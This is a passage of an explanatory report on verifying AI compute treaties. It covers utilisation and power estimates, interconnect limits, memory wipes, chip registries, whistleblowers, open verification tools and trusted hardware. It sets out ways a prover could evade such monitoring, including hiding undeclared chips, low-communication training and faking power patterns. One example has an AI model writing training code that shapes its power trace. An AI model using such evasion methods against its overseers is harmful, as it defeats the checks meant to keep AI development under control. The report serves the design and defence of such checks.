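Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s and the verifier assumes that the declared job can't run at more than 40% utilisation. If the operator has secretly reached 50%, the job needs only four-fifths of the chip-hours that the verifier allows for it. That leaves a fifth of the site, or 20,000 chips, for undeclared work. At 50% utilisation, those chips would pass the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about four months. In general, the share of the site that can stay hidden is 1 − *u*ᵥ/*u*ₚ, where *u*ᵥ is the verifier's estimate of the maximum utilisation and *u*ₚ is the utilisation the operator actually achieves.

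If the verifier cautiously assumes 50%, an honest operator that manages only 40% will be unable to explain a fifth of its chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such an operator improve its software, although rivals may not want to share technology with each other. Even an error of 2% could hide 2,000 undeclared chips in a data centre with 100,000, and 20,000 in one with a million.

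A verifier can also estimate how much computing the chips did by multiplying the energy they used by the number of operations they perform per unit of energy. That number changes with the type of arithmetic, the chips' clock speed and the weather. When Meta trained Llama 3, the training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day. Chips also often repeat calculations during training because this can be faster than storing the results and fetching them again, so an operator could pass off secret work as repetition. The verifier could forbid repetition, but this would make training substantially less efficient. The method works better for inference, where chips don't normally repeat operations.

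A few ordinary meters can measure a whole building's power use, but their readings include cooling and all other equipment. Measuring each chip would reduce the error, but might require redesigned servers and millions of sensors. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and generators. They could compare the metered power with the heat leaving the building.

The verifier can also check whether the rise and fall of power use fits the declared job, but a prover can fake this pattern too. In one informal demonstration, an AI model wrote a small training program whose power use, plotted on a graph, roughly traced the outline of a reclining man. The program ran only genuine training calculations and produced the shape by changing their order and size. A matching pattern is therefore weak evidence of honesty, though a mismatch would still give inspectors reason to look more closely.

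Baker and colleagues conclude that external sensors are best suited to rules that can tolerate a fairly small share of undeclared work. They expect undeclared work on that scale to become less acceptable as algorithms improve.

### Limiting the links between racks

The parties could make a data centre poorly suited to training instead of measuring every operation. In a large training run, many groups of chips process different data and must combine their corrections to the model's weights after each step. In inference, each group can process its own requests without exchanging data with the others. Inspectors could therefore remove the fast network that joins the racks and cap the speed of the ordinary one.

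In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested the idea of limiting traffic between servers, using two servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Traffic between the servers averaged about 1 gigabyte a second during training and about 10 kilobytes a second during inference, a 100,000-fold difference. They found that a limit of 1 megabyte a second would stop their training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. Traffic stayed well below that limit when generating text and video, but reached peaks of about 700 kilobytes a second when generating images. Loading a model onto the chips exceeded the limit, so the parties would need an exception for approved model files.

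A full rack would need a higher limit, perhaps 10 megabytes a second. For a model with a trillion weights, one update takes up about a terabyte if each correction occupies a single byte. Sending it would take

10¹² bytes / 10⁷ bytes per second = 100,000 seconds,

or about 28 hours. If the chips need ten seconds to calculate each update, waiting for the link would slow training roughly 10,000-fold.

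This barrier is much weaker against training methods that reduce communication, in which each group trains alone for many steps and then exchanges a single summary, which may be compressed. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin had their two servers exchange updates only every 500 steps, total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. At 1 megabyte a second, sending it would take about 28 hours instead of almost four months.

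An informal estimate, based on the compression in a smaller public training run, puts the slowdown for the trillion-weight model at about tenfold instead of 10,000-fold. That run involved only 20 groups, while a frontier run would need thousands, and there is little evidence about how well these methods work at that scale. Further advances may also make a limit that is adequate this year too generous.

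Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that the mechanism withstands basic attempts to get around it but has major downsides. In their prototype, the party being checked installs the monitoring software and vouches for its reports, so a hostile government could falsify them. The engineering company Amodo Design has built a limiter that runs on separate network processors, which would at least move enforcement of the limit off the computers doing the work.

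A cheat might also try to move data without the cables, for example through hidden radio equipment. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues that the defences don't have to be perfect, because a few thousand bits a second is too slow for training in which chips synchronise at every step. At 1,000 bits a second, a one-terabyte update would take about 250 years.

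### Wiping the chips' memory

Even with slow links, a rack can train on its own and build up changes to a model over weeks. The verifier can interrupt this by making the prover periodically erase all the rack's memory and reload only approved files. If the wipes are less than 28 hours apart, a rack on a 10-megabyte-per-second link doesn't have time to receive one full update for the trillion-weight model. Cankaya lists memory wiping and resource accounting as additional defences in a system built around network taps.

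The verifier can't take the prover's word that a machine's memory is empty, so it has the prover overwrite the memory. The verifier sends a short starting value, from which the machine calculates a table of numbers large enough to fill the memory. Each number depends on earlier ones. The verifier then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows about a millisecond for each reply. If the machine had kept other data at one of those locations, it would have to recalculate the missing number, which would take too long. In Amodo's set-up, the main processor could perform about 41,000 of the necessary calculations in a millisecond, but recalculating a number would take at least 65,536 calculations.

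Amodo first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and wiped more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory along with an attached drive. The company then ran tests on a server with Nvidia H200 chips. Based on those tests, samdorey estimates in *Memory Wipes* that wiping one tray of a rack with Nvidia's newer GB200 chips would take about 43 minutes without its disks and over 24 hours with them. These figures correct an earlier version of the analysis that left out part of the security requirement. Amodo has not yet measured either time on a GB200.

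The disks are slow because they hold so much, about 15 terabytes per tray, and can't sustain their advertised speed. Amodo's one-terabyte test drive was sold as writing 4,000 megabytes a second, but it slowed sharply after about 12 gigabytes and averaged around 160 megabytes a second over the whole disk.

Whether the idea is practical depends on how long the wipe takes. A daily wipe of 43 minutes would take up 3% of the operator's computing time, but one of 24 hours would leave no time for anything else. Amodo plans to investigate writing to several disks at once, using the AI chips to help generate the numbers, and wiping only part of each system at a time. A data centre could also keep its disks outside the racks. The racks would then need only the short wipe, although someone would still have to check the separate storage.

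It is less clear how much memory would survive a wipe. samdorey expects that a minimal operating system could reduce the unwipeable part to less than 1 gibibyte (slightly over a billion bytes). But solid-state drives contain spare storage that the computer can't normally reach, about 110 terabytes for a full rack according to an outside estimate based on Amodo's earlier figures. A prover might be able to use this storage by reprogramming the drives. Moving the disks out of the racks would also remove most of this problem. Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe the memory in network switches.

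The prover must also erase everything at once. If inspectors wiped one tray at a time, the prover could move its secret data off each tray before they reached it.

### Following chips and electricity

These instruments can only detect computing in data centres where someone has installed them. To find other data centres, a verifier could start with the supply of chips. A registry would record each advanced chip's identity, owner and location from the factory until its destruction, and inspectors would check random samples of the chips on site. If an owner had diverted 2% of its chips, checking 150 of them at random would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The chips would need identities that are hard to copy, or the owner could show the same chip at two sites.

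Tracking chips is easier because production is concentrated at TSMC, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board points out. Baker and colleagues think a chip registry could exempt people who own only a few chips. They expect chips already sold to be harder to track, because some may have passed through several owners before anyone started keeping records.

A more ambitious solution would be to make chips that refuse to do forbidden work, or that slow down unless they regularly receive a new licence. A diverted chip would then be of little use. But the owner of a hidden site could spend months undisturbed trying to disable these restrictions. Existing chips would also need replacing, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

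Satellites can also help find large data centres by photographing construction and looking for heat with infrared cameras. These sites often have their own substations or stand next to power plants, and they use an unusually large amount of electricity for their floor area. An H100, including its share of the server and cooling, draws very roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so a hidden site with 20,000 of them would need about 28 megawatts.

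However, many factories use that much electricity, and a state could divide the chips among several buildings or put them underground. Tracing the electricity isn't easy either, because one plant can supply many users through a grid. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement. They treat public information, suppliers' records and visits to suspicious buildings the same way, because a determined state could evade them.

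A state that hides a data centre from one detection method may make it easier to find by another. Putting a data centre underwater hides it from satellites, but few companies know how to build one, and any of their employees might reveal it. A state could also hide chips inside a declared data centre. Inspectors could check the building's plans and visit during construction, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear facilities, to make sure that it contains no secret rooms.

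Public information leaves large gaps even when nobody is trying to hide anything. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a dataset of more than 500 AI supercomputers drawn from public sources, and estimates that it covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity. Most of the rest probably belongs to companies that had no reason to publish details. A verifier with sales records would do much better, but one without them could easily mistake an ordinary unreported site for a secret one.

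### Asking the people who know

Baker and colleagues put more weight on people. Whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies can each reveal any kind of violation, from a false training record to a secret building, and none requires new equipment. Large AI projects involve many possible witnesses. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for its first Gemini models. A hidden data centre would also need builders, electricians, suppliers and officials.

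If 200 people know about a violation and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the verifier has an 87% chance of hearing from at least one. If the state restricts the secret to 20 people, the chance falls to 18%. In practice it could be lower still, because people's decisions to report aren't independent. A government that can frighten or persuade one person into silence can probably do the same to the rest.

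An ordinary telephone hotline would be of little use to someone whose government monitors their phone. Baker and colleagues propose that staff regularly visit an office guarded by the verifier. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that the visits would not reveal who had reported something. Employees could also read the declarations about their own work on a screen that neither side's representatives could see. An engineer who spent March training a model on a cluster would then notice if the company had declared the cluster idle that month, even without knowing that the training broke a rule.

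The verifier could offer whistleblowers money or asylum. Rewards might encourage false accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when other evidence confirms the report. Staff could also visit the verifier regularly, but TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each employ around 100,000 people, so the verifier would have to choose the most relevant staff and check that the company hadn't sent impostors.

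Interviews can also expose a violation when people trying to conceal it give conflicting accounts. To protect trade secrets, the parties would have to agree on the questions beforehand, which would let a dishonest company rehearse its answers. A reliable lie detector would make interviews much more useful, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing one because governments could abuse it.

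Intelligence agencies can look for undeclared computing without the prover's cooperation by recruiting sources, intercepting communications and breaking into computers. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from them. But intelligence agencies may be unable to share their evidence without exposing a source. Countries with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each has a strong interest in catching the other's violations, but they would depend on what those two governments chose to disclose.

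All three methods could start quickly, but nobody knows how well they would work against a major state that selects loyal staff and tells each of them as little as possible. They will probably become less effective as AI systems take over more of the research, because a secret project will need fewer people. Baker and colleagues suggest training AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Someone could remove that training, but that would add another person who knew about the violation.

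### How much could stay hidden?

The most detailed public estimates come from "AI 2040: Plan A", a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It recommends that the United States and China move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can audit, and delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, reports the scenario's estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Most of these are in huge, conspicuous data centres, and the governments would trace the others through the customer records of Nvidia, TSMC and other firms.

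The estimate assumes that both governments want the agreement, open their companies' records and jointly inspect the chip factories. It also assumes that monitoring equipment now in development will be ready within one or two years. The unmonitored share might be as low as 0.1%, but that is the optimistic end of the estimate's 80% confidence interval. Nobody has carried out a search like this, so these figures are forecasts.

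A small share can still be a large number of chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world's AI computing at around 20 million H100s, of which 1.5% would be 300,000 and 0.1% would be 20,000. At 40% utilisation, 300,000 chips would pass 10²⁶ operations in less than ten days, and 20,000 in under five months. Even the optimistic figure of 0.1% would therefore be too high for a treaty that banned every training run above 10²⁶ operations.

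Plan A examines when a hidden project could overtake everyone else and, according to Astral Codex Ten, calculates that a state with the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In one branch of the scenario, the hidden project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, or 0.25% of the world's roughly 200 million at the start of 2029. That share would keep falling as long as every new chip went to a monitored site.

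Better algorithms work in the cheat's favour because they allow the same chips to do more. If a state has hidden a share *h* of the world's chips, and improved algorithms multiply what a chip can achieve by *g* each year, the hidden chips will match what the whole world's chips could do at the start after

*t* = ln(1/*h*) / ln *g*

years.

| Hidden share | Algorithms improve by 30% a year | Improve twofold a year | Improve threefold a year |
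|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (300,000 H100s) | 16 years | 6 years | 4 years |
| 0.1% (20,000 H100s) | 26 years | 10 years | 6 years |

By this measure, a hidden 1.5% of computing stays behind for a decade only if algorithms improve by less than about 52% a year. The calculation leaves out chip failures, which help the verifier, and newly smuggled chips, which help the cheat. Honest developers would also benefit from better algorithms, so the hidden project could reach a dangerous capability without overtaking them. The delay is therefore more reassuring to a government that fears losing a race than to one that fears an accident or a new weapon.

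Plan A includes measures to slow algorithmic progress, but critics doubt that they are strong enough. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter warned that researchers could discover and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. If so, a small hidden site would gain less from such progress than the table assumes. The study of Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 that Scher cites gives more cause for concern, because many of the innovations needed only a few chips, though some may pay off only in large models.

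The first commenter wanted governments to restrict publication of new methods, which would make it harder for a secret project to copy them. The plan's defenders objected that secrecy would also prevent outsiders from judging how dangerous the monitored systems were. And if American and Chinese officials worked in each other's laboratories, as the critic proposed, both governments would learn of any extremely efficient algorithm, and either could then run it at a site too small for the other to find.

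## How much of the system can be built from open tools?

A party that can't examine the software and equipment used for these checks has to take the supplier's word for how they work. *Open* tools partly avoid this problem, because their source code or hardware design is public and their licence lets anyone inspect, reuse and change it. Most of the software for an assurance mechanism already exists in open form, and companies use some of it every day. The physical equipment is much less developed. In 2025, Baker and colleagues listed the design and manufacture of suitable network taps and sensors among the unsolved problems, and engineers have since built only prototypes.

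### Test software

The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is a framework for testing language models. It has ready-made parts for writing prompts, giving a model tools, holding longer conversations and having one model grade another's answers. *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), released on 26 September, is still labelled beta. A change to the scoring code can change a score, so a rule that relies on Inspect would have to name the exact version.

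Singapore designed its AI Verify toolkit mainly for older kinds of AI, such as programs that classify images. The AI Verify Foundation's *Moonshot* tests language models with benchmarks and *red-teaming*, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. According to its instructions, the *aiverify-moonshot* package can't run any test until the user has installed the test data separately, so a record of a Moonshot test needs the fingerprints of both the program and the data. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, recommends further tests, which IMDA is gradually adding to Moonshot.

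None of this software can identify the weights behind an answer. A tester who reaches a model over the internet sees only the name that the developer's server reports, so linking the test log to the model requires another method.

### Signed models and public logs

Sigstore, a set of signing tools that many software developers use, includes one for AI models. Version 1.0 of that tool came out in April 2025. It hashes each of the many files in a large model and signs the list of hashes, so verification fails if any file changes.

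A developer could still sign two models, and show one to the tester and the other to customers. A public log makes this harder. The log's operator hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single *root* hash covers everything. This structure is called a *Merkle tree*. To prove that the log contains an entry, the operator supplies one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree, and the user recomputes the root. For a log with *n* entries, the proof needs about log₂ *n* hashes, so a log with a billion entries needs a proof of 30 hashes, which is less than a kilobyte. A similar proof shows that today's log extends yesterday's without deleting or changing anything.

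The operator could also keep two logs and show a different one to each government. Independent *witnesses* can prevent this by signing every root they see and comparing the roots. The United States and China could each run a witness, but they would have to set it up. They would also have to accept that a log reveals how often a developer finishes a new model, unless the developer posts dummy entries on a fixed schedule.

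### Attestation and security chips

Veraison, an open project, checks attestations from several makes of hardware, and Nvidia publishes code for checking its own chips. The AI chips that produce the attestations are still proprietary.

Some smaller security chips are open. OpenTitan is a published design for a chip that holds a signing key and checks a server's basic software before the server starts. It went into commercial production in 2025. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have developed a similar open design, Caliptra, to build into larger processors. An open component inside a closed chip can report which software it measured, but outsiders still can't inspect the circuits around it. Baker and colleagues want thoroughly vetted open designs for secure start-up, confidential computing and tamper protection, which the leading chip makers would then adopt.

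### Inference engines and proofs

vLLM and Hugging Face's transformers, the two packages in which Cankaya obtained bit-exact results, are both open. Operators can therefore build repeatable inference on software they already know, provided they record the batch sizes and other conditions. But many large developers serve their models with private software, which was already an obstacle in Google's double-blind pilot.

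An open engine is also of limited use if the weights are secret. Cankaya points out in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that a published tool for checking companies that serve the Chinese model Kimi works only because anyone can run Kimi's weights for comparison. For a proprietary model, a third party or the hardware would have to confirm the result.

Open libraries for zero-knowledge proofs mostly come from cryptocurrency projects, so attackers have a strong incentive to look for flaws in them, but the computations involved are tiny by AI standards. *ZKML*, a system from the University of Illinois, proves the outputs of AI models using one of these libraries, halo2. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, reports that work by the same group and others has been closing the speed gap over the past two years. It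 describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

### Taps and sensors

In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps on a data centre's external links would cost less than 0.01% of the centre's price. For a $10 billion site, that is under $1 million. Taps on the much faster internal links would probably have to be phased in.

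Engineers can build a demonstration tap from a *smartNIC*, a network card with its own processor, or from an *FPGA*, a chip whose circuits can be configured after manufacture. The smartNIC is easier to experiment with, but the FPGA is more secure because it can work without running software. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, a group called Ulyssean built a physical tap in 2025 and Amodo Design built one in 2026.

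Sarbakysh and Moskvin published the code for their monitor, which measures how much data passes between servers. They built it around Prometheus, a widely used open database for such readings. The monitor takes a sample every 15 seconds, which is enough for a five-minute average. Individual bursts of traffic last milliseconds or less, so catching them would take a custom system.

| Layer | Open project | Who maintains it | Licence | State |
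|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | MIT | Beta, with frequent releases |
| Tests | Moonshot | AI Verify Foundation | Apache 2.0 | Working; separate test data |
| Signatures and logs | Sigstore | Open Source Security Foundation | Apache 2.0 | Mature for software, newer for models |
| Attestation checks | Veraison | Confidential Computing Consortium | Apache 2.0 | Working, but relies on closed chips |
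| Security chips | OpenTitan | lowRISC, a British non-profit | Apache 2.0 | In production |
| Inference | vLLM | PyTorch Foundation | Apache 2.0 | Widely used; needs extra record-keeping |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | halo2 | Electric Coin Company | MIT or Apache 2.0 | Tested in payments; slow for large models |
| Taps and sensors | Published designs and test code | Small research teams | Varies | Prototypes and simulations |

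### Is the model in use the one that was tested?

Combining these parts is harder than finding them. A good first claim to verify is that the model now being served is the one that was tested. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that proving which version of a model is running looks technically feasible with current methods and would be commercially useful. Developers have their own reasons to want this proof, since it would also show whether an employee or intruder had swapped the model. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that ties a model's outputs to a specific set of weights.

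Suppose a developer finishes a model in March, has it tested in April and starts selling it in May.

| Stage | Record, and the open tool that makes or checks it | What still rests on trust |
|---|---|---|
| March: finish the model | A signed list of the weight files' hashes, with fingerprint F, in a public log (Sigstore) | Nobody has stolen the signing key, and everyone sees the same log |
| April: test it | A signed score for F, with hashes of the questions and test software (Inspect, running in an enclave) | The tester's skill; the maker of the chip |
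| April: approve it | A log entry that lists F, the serving software, the standing instructions and the safeguards | The judgement of the body that approves it |
| May: start the servers | An attestation that each machine has loaded an approved combination (OpenTitan, Veraison) | The chips, and everyone who has had physical access to them |
| From May: serve users | Hashes of all traffic in and out (network taps) | The taps cover every cable |
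| Later: spot-check | A rerun of sampled requests with F (vLLM, in a sealed facility) | Each side's own computer, and the guards |
| Later: report | A signed finding in the public log | The verifier reports everything it finds |

Even if the developer is honest, the launched model's fingerprint may not match the tested one's. Developers often compress a model's weights before serving it, or split them up differently, and either changes the fingerprint. The developer could log the fingerprints before and after the conversion, and run the conversion program in an enclave to prove that one file came from the other. But compression can also change how a model behaves, so the April score may no longer apply. It is safer to test the exact files that will be used at launch.

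Another gap is that attestation shows that a machine loaded F, but not that a particular user's request reached that machine. A developer could keep a few attested servers for inspectors and send most customers' requests to other servers. A customer can avoid this by using an encrypted connection that ends inside the attested enclave. A foreign verifier isn't party to that connection, so it has to rely on taps and reruns.

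If the developer serves the model with private software, a rerun in vLLM may round numbers differently, and the verifier then has to accept approximate matches. Alternatively, the developer can bring its private software into the sealed facility, but the verifier would then be running code that it didn't write and may not be allowed to read in full.

A competent team could probably build the March-to-May stages from existing software and commercial chips, if the model has published weights and runs on a handful of servers. That may be enough for a hospital or a small government buying an AI service. A rival state would also want the taps and the sealed facility, which nobody can buy yet.

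### What engineers are building

Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot, still being built, that combines network taps with DiFR's approximate matching on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo also asks governments and AI companies to say which claims matter most, because some verification tools work for only one claim.

Amodo has also graded progress on the 17 pieces of engineering that the AI Futures Project's Plan A needs for taps and recomputation. *Fides*, an independent open-source project, gives the totals as four active, six not started, seven not on track and one uncertain. These add up to 18, so at least one of them must be wrong. *Fides* and the start-up Lucid Computing between them identify the status of twelve:

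- Active: recomputation methods, and ways to cope with inference that doesn't repeat exactly.
- Not started: new types of tap and bandwidth limits, a repeatable inference system, repeatable network traffic, and adversarial testing of recomputation.
- Not on track: reporting of results, security of the recomputation servers, devices that block hidden signals, installation of taps, and physical security and audits.
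- Uncertain: memory wipes.

Researchers can do the active work on a few rented chips, but most of the remaining work needs access to a real data centre and people willing to attack the equipment.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a project meant to provide both. Lucid is fitting equipment to two servers, each with eight H100s, at a government-funded research institute that will keep running its normal workloads on them. The equipment has to support claims about where the chips are, what they are being used for, and which model they have loaded.

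An FPGA card starts before the rest of the server, checks the basic software and signs the power readings. A programmable network card limits the traffic and commits to statistics about it without storing its contents. Another device in the cluster compares these signals with a signed list of declared jobs and the chips' attestations. It then issues a receipt that contains the hash of the previous one, so nobody can remove a receipt without breaking the chain.

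The institute's red team decides how to attack the system, and Lucid doesn't see the test plan in advance. The attacks will include replacing the memory chips that hold basic software, forging attestations, faking power readings and sending data by hidden routes. Both sides agree on publication rules before testing starts, and the results will be published even if the system fails. This arrangement is the most valuable part of the project, because designers rarely search their own work for flaws as hard as an outsider would.

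Lucid's targets are modest. It aims to estimate computing from power use to within 10%, but at a large site that margin could still hide a lot of undeclared work. It also promises to fix every serious vulnerability that the testers find, which means little unless they search thoroughly. Lucid says that the result will not be good enough for a treaty and that nobody knows how to scale it from 16 chips to 100,000. After 18 months, it expects to have an open reference design, published formats for job lists and receipts, and a test method that others can reuse.

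### A simulation anyone can run

*Fides* simulates the records that AI chips would produce, so it needs no data centre. Its code is available under the MIT licence, with 108 automated tests. It commits to the simulated records in a Merkle tree, lets a verifier pick samples and keeps a signed log of the results. In its demonstration, a device slips one training step into each batch of inference work. The verifier has about a 46% chance of catching the device in any one round and a more than 99.7% chance over ten rounds. In one run, it caught the device in the third round.

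*Fides* also includes a method that doesn't rely on sampling. It represents operations by prime numbers and multiplies together the primes for everything the device did, giving a product *u*. The prover publishes only *gᵘ* mod *N*, where *N* is the product of two large primes that nobody should know. To prove that a forbidden operation with prime *x* is absent, the prover has to find whole numbers *a* and *b* such that

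*au* + *bx* = 1.

Suppose the permitted operations have the primes 3, 5 and 7, so *u* is 105, and the forbidden one has the prime 11. Then 2 × 105 − 19 × 11 = 1, and the proof works. If the device had also recorded the forbidden operation, *u* would be a multiple of 11, so both terms would be multiples of 11 and their difference could not be 1. The verifier can check a disguised version of this equation without learning *u*.

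This method caught the simulated cheat in all 20 trials. But it covers only the operations that went into the product, so a device that leaves out the forbidden operation would still pass. The program that creates *N* could also keep the two primes, and anyone who knows them can forge proofs. *Fides* acknowledges this second weakness and says a real system would need a trusted third party, or several parties working together, to create *N*.

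Of the 17 pieces of work in Plan A, *Fides* counts six as purely physical and beyond any software project. It claims to address seven of the other eleven directly and two partially. Even those seven exist only in simulation, and the next step would be to run the program on records from real chips.

### FlexHEG

The most ambitious open design is the *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or FlexHEG, which James Petrie and colleagues set out in a series of papers in 2025. It would place a second processor next to each AI chip to monitor the chip and, if the parties agree, block forbidden work. A tamper-resistant enclosure would protect both. The hardware and software would be open source so that rival governments could examine them. The parties could update the rules without replacing the equipment.

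Baker and colleagues treat FlexHEGs as a kind of network tap. They note that simpler taps could be added to existing chips, while the strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip. That redesign would take years, and some researchers have since turned to designs that are quicker to build. Lucid's two cards do part of the monitoring on ordinary servers. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues proposed in April 2026 needs no processor that both sides trust. In the working paper, Cankaya recommends that the field "strongly de-prioritizes" attempts to make general-purpose processors or AI chips that two rival states can both trust. None of these projects combines the second processor, the enclosure and the ability to block work, so the full FlexHEG remains a proposal.

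### What others can do with a published design

FlexHEG's designers chose openness so that rivals could inspect the design. A recent case from cryptography shows how inspection can help. Cryspen publishes a cryptographic library, parts of which come with mathematical proofs that the code is correct. In February 2026, Symbolic Software (2026) reported two errors in the library's code for a new standard type of digital signature, one of them in the step that checks whether a signature is valid. It also found that a mistaken assumption had undermined some of the proofs. Outsiders could find these flaws because they could read the code and the proofs. By Symbolic Software's account, Cryspen fixed both code errors within about three weeks. Formally verified code still needs checking, because its proofs can rest on false assumptions.

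Publication also lets each government rebuild a program from source and compare its hash with the one in an attestation. A match ties the running program to the published code only if the *compiler*, the tool that turns source code into a working program, has not been tampered with. In 1984, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly adds a back door to the programs it builds, including new copies of itself. David Wheeler later popularised a defence. The checker uses an unrelated compiler to build the suspect compiler from its source, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If builds are reproducible and neither compiler has been tampered with, the final file should be identical to the suspect compiler's. Two rival states could each run this check with a compiler of their own.

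They could also write separate versions of the whole checking program and accept a verdict only when the versions agree. If two versions each missed one violation in a thousand, and their mistakes were independent, both would miss the same violation only once in a million. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written independently to the same specification, and the programs failed together much more often than they would have by chance. Separate versions are still worth having, but they give less protection than they would if their mistakes were independent.

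### Can attackers read it too?

Publishing a design lets attackers study it, and AI has made this risk more serious. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in early 2026 after the model had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anyone with a comparable model could search a published tap design for weaknesses.

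However, secrecy would offer little protection between states. The verifier's equipment is in the prover's building, and in Cankaya's threat model a government can practise its attacks on replicas. That government would eventually learn how the equipment works, while independent researchers who might have reported a flaw would know nothing about the equipment. The defenders can also use AI to look for flaws.

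The treaty parties may be slower to fix flaws than an ordinary company, which can install an update overnight. A change to treaty equipment alters its fingerprint and needs the approval of both governments, who may suspect each other's motives. This is a good reason to keep the exposed parts very simple, as Cankaya proposes for the taps, and to agree in advance on a procedure for urgent repairs.

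How much openness helps an attacker also depends on the method. Knowing how random sampling works doesn't help a prover cheat if the verifier picks the sample after the prover has committed to the records. But a classifier that recognises training by its typical power use or timing is much easier to fool once its rules are public. *Fides* describes its classifier as intentionally simple and not robust against an adversary. Even in an open system, signing keys and test questions have to stay secret, but unlike a design, they can be replaced if they leak.

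### What openness can't supply

Someone also has to maintain the code. A contributor to XZ Utils, a small compression program included in many Linux systems, spent more than two years gaining the maintainer's trust, then used it in 2024 to plant a back door in the program. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the back door after noticing that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. One piece of the attack was in the packaged release but not in the public code repository. Comparing the two would have revealed it, but apparently nobody had done so.

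A free licence doesn't fund a tool's maintenance. When researchers announced the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL in 2014, the library protected much of the world's web traffic, but its foundation was receiving only about $2,000 a year in donations. Tools for verifying AI agreements have far fewer users and could easily end up in the same position. A treaty that relies on open software should therefore include a budget for maintaining that software.

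Whoever maintains the official version of a tool also has power over its users. Inspect belongs to a British government institute and Moonshot to a foundation set up by Singapore's government. Any country may copy and modify them, but an agreement would have to specify one version, and its maintainer would decide what went into the next. In October 2024, Linux maintainers removed about a dozen Russian developers from the project's official list of maintainers because of legal requirements linked to sanctions. A Chinese ministry could reasonably ask what would happen to its engineers' contributions in a similar dispute. The parties could reduce this risk by keeping their own copies and requiring joint approval of each release.

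Hardware poses a further problem because a chip, unlike software, can't be hashed. A government can download the OpenTitan design and check every line, but the manufactured chip may contain extra circuits or subtle changes that aren't in the design. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned chip with its published design as an unsolved research problem. Even a perfect match would apply only to the chip that was scanned.

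## Why would rivals trust the checking equipment?

Both the verifier and the prover, whose data centre is being checked, must be able to trust the checking device. The prover fears that the device will be used to steal secrets, because it handles customers' messages and sometimes model weights. The verifier fears that it will give false readings, because it sits in the prover's building, where the prover's engineers could alter it or feed it false signals.

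Nuclear inspectors face the same problem and have names for the two tasks. The host *certifies* a device by checking that it reveals no secrets, and the inspector *authenticates* it by checking that its results are genuine. These tasks conflict because the inspector may need to examine the device after the measurement, when it has already handled the host's secrets (Kütt and Glaser, 2019, *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*). Kütt and Glaser judged that thirty years of research had not produced a device that satisfied both sides.

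### Chips from someone else's factory

Comparing a finished chip with its published design may not rule out sabotage. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip without adding or moving any circuit, by changing the *dopants*, the traces of other elements that control how silicon conducts electricity. According to Cankaya, such a change is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. A saboteur could also tamper with a circuit design that the chip's maker buys from another firm, or swap the silicon when the chip goes into its casing. Software updates can't repair these flaws. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and others, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

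Even a simple network tap is hard for rivals to trust, because it needs a sophisticated signal processor to turn pulses of light into bits. Cankaya quotes a review of arms-control research that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

Governments have good reason to be suspicious. In 2020, the *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines to more than 100 countries. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that there were any.

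### Showing inspectors only a yes or no

Treaties between Washington and Moscow have mostly limited missiles and bombers, which inspectors can count without learning how a warhead works. Warheads are harder to verify because the radiation that identifies one also reveals secrets of its design. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) notes that no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantling of another's warheads under an arms-control agreement.

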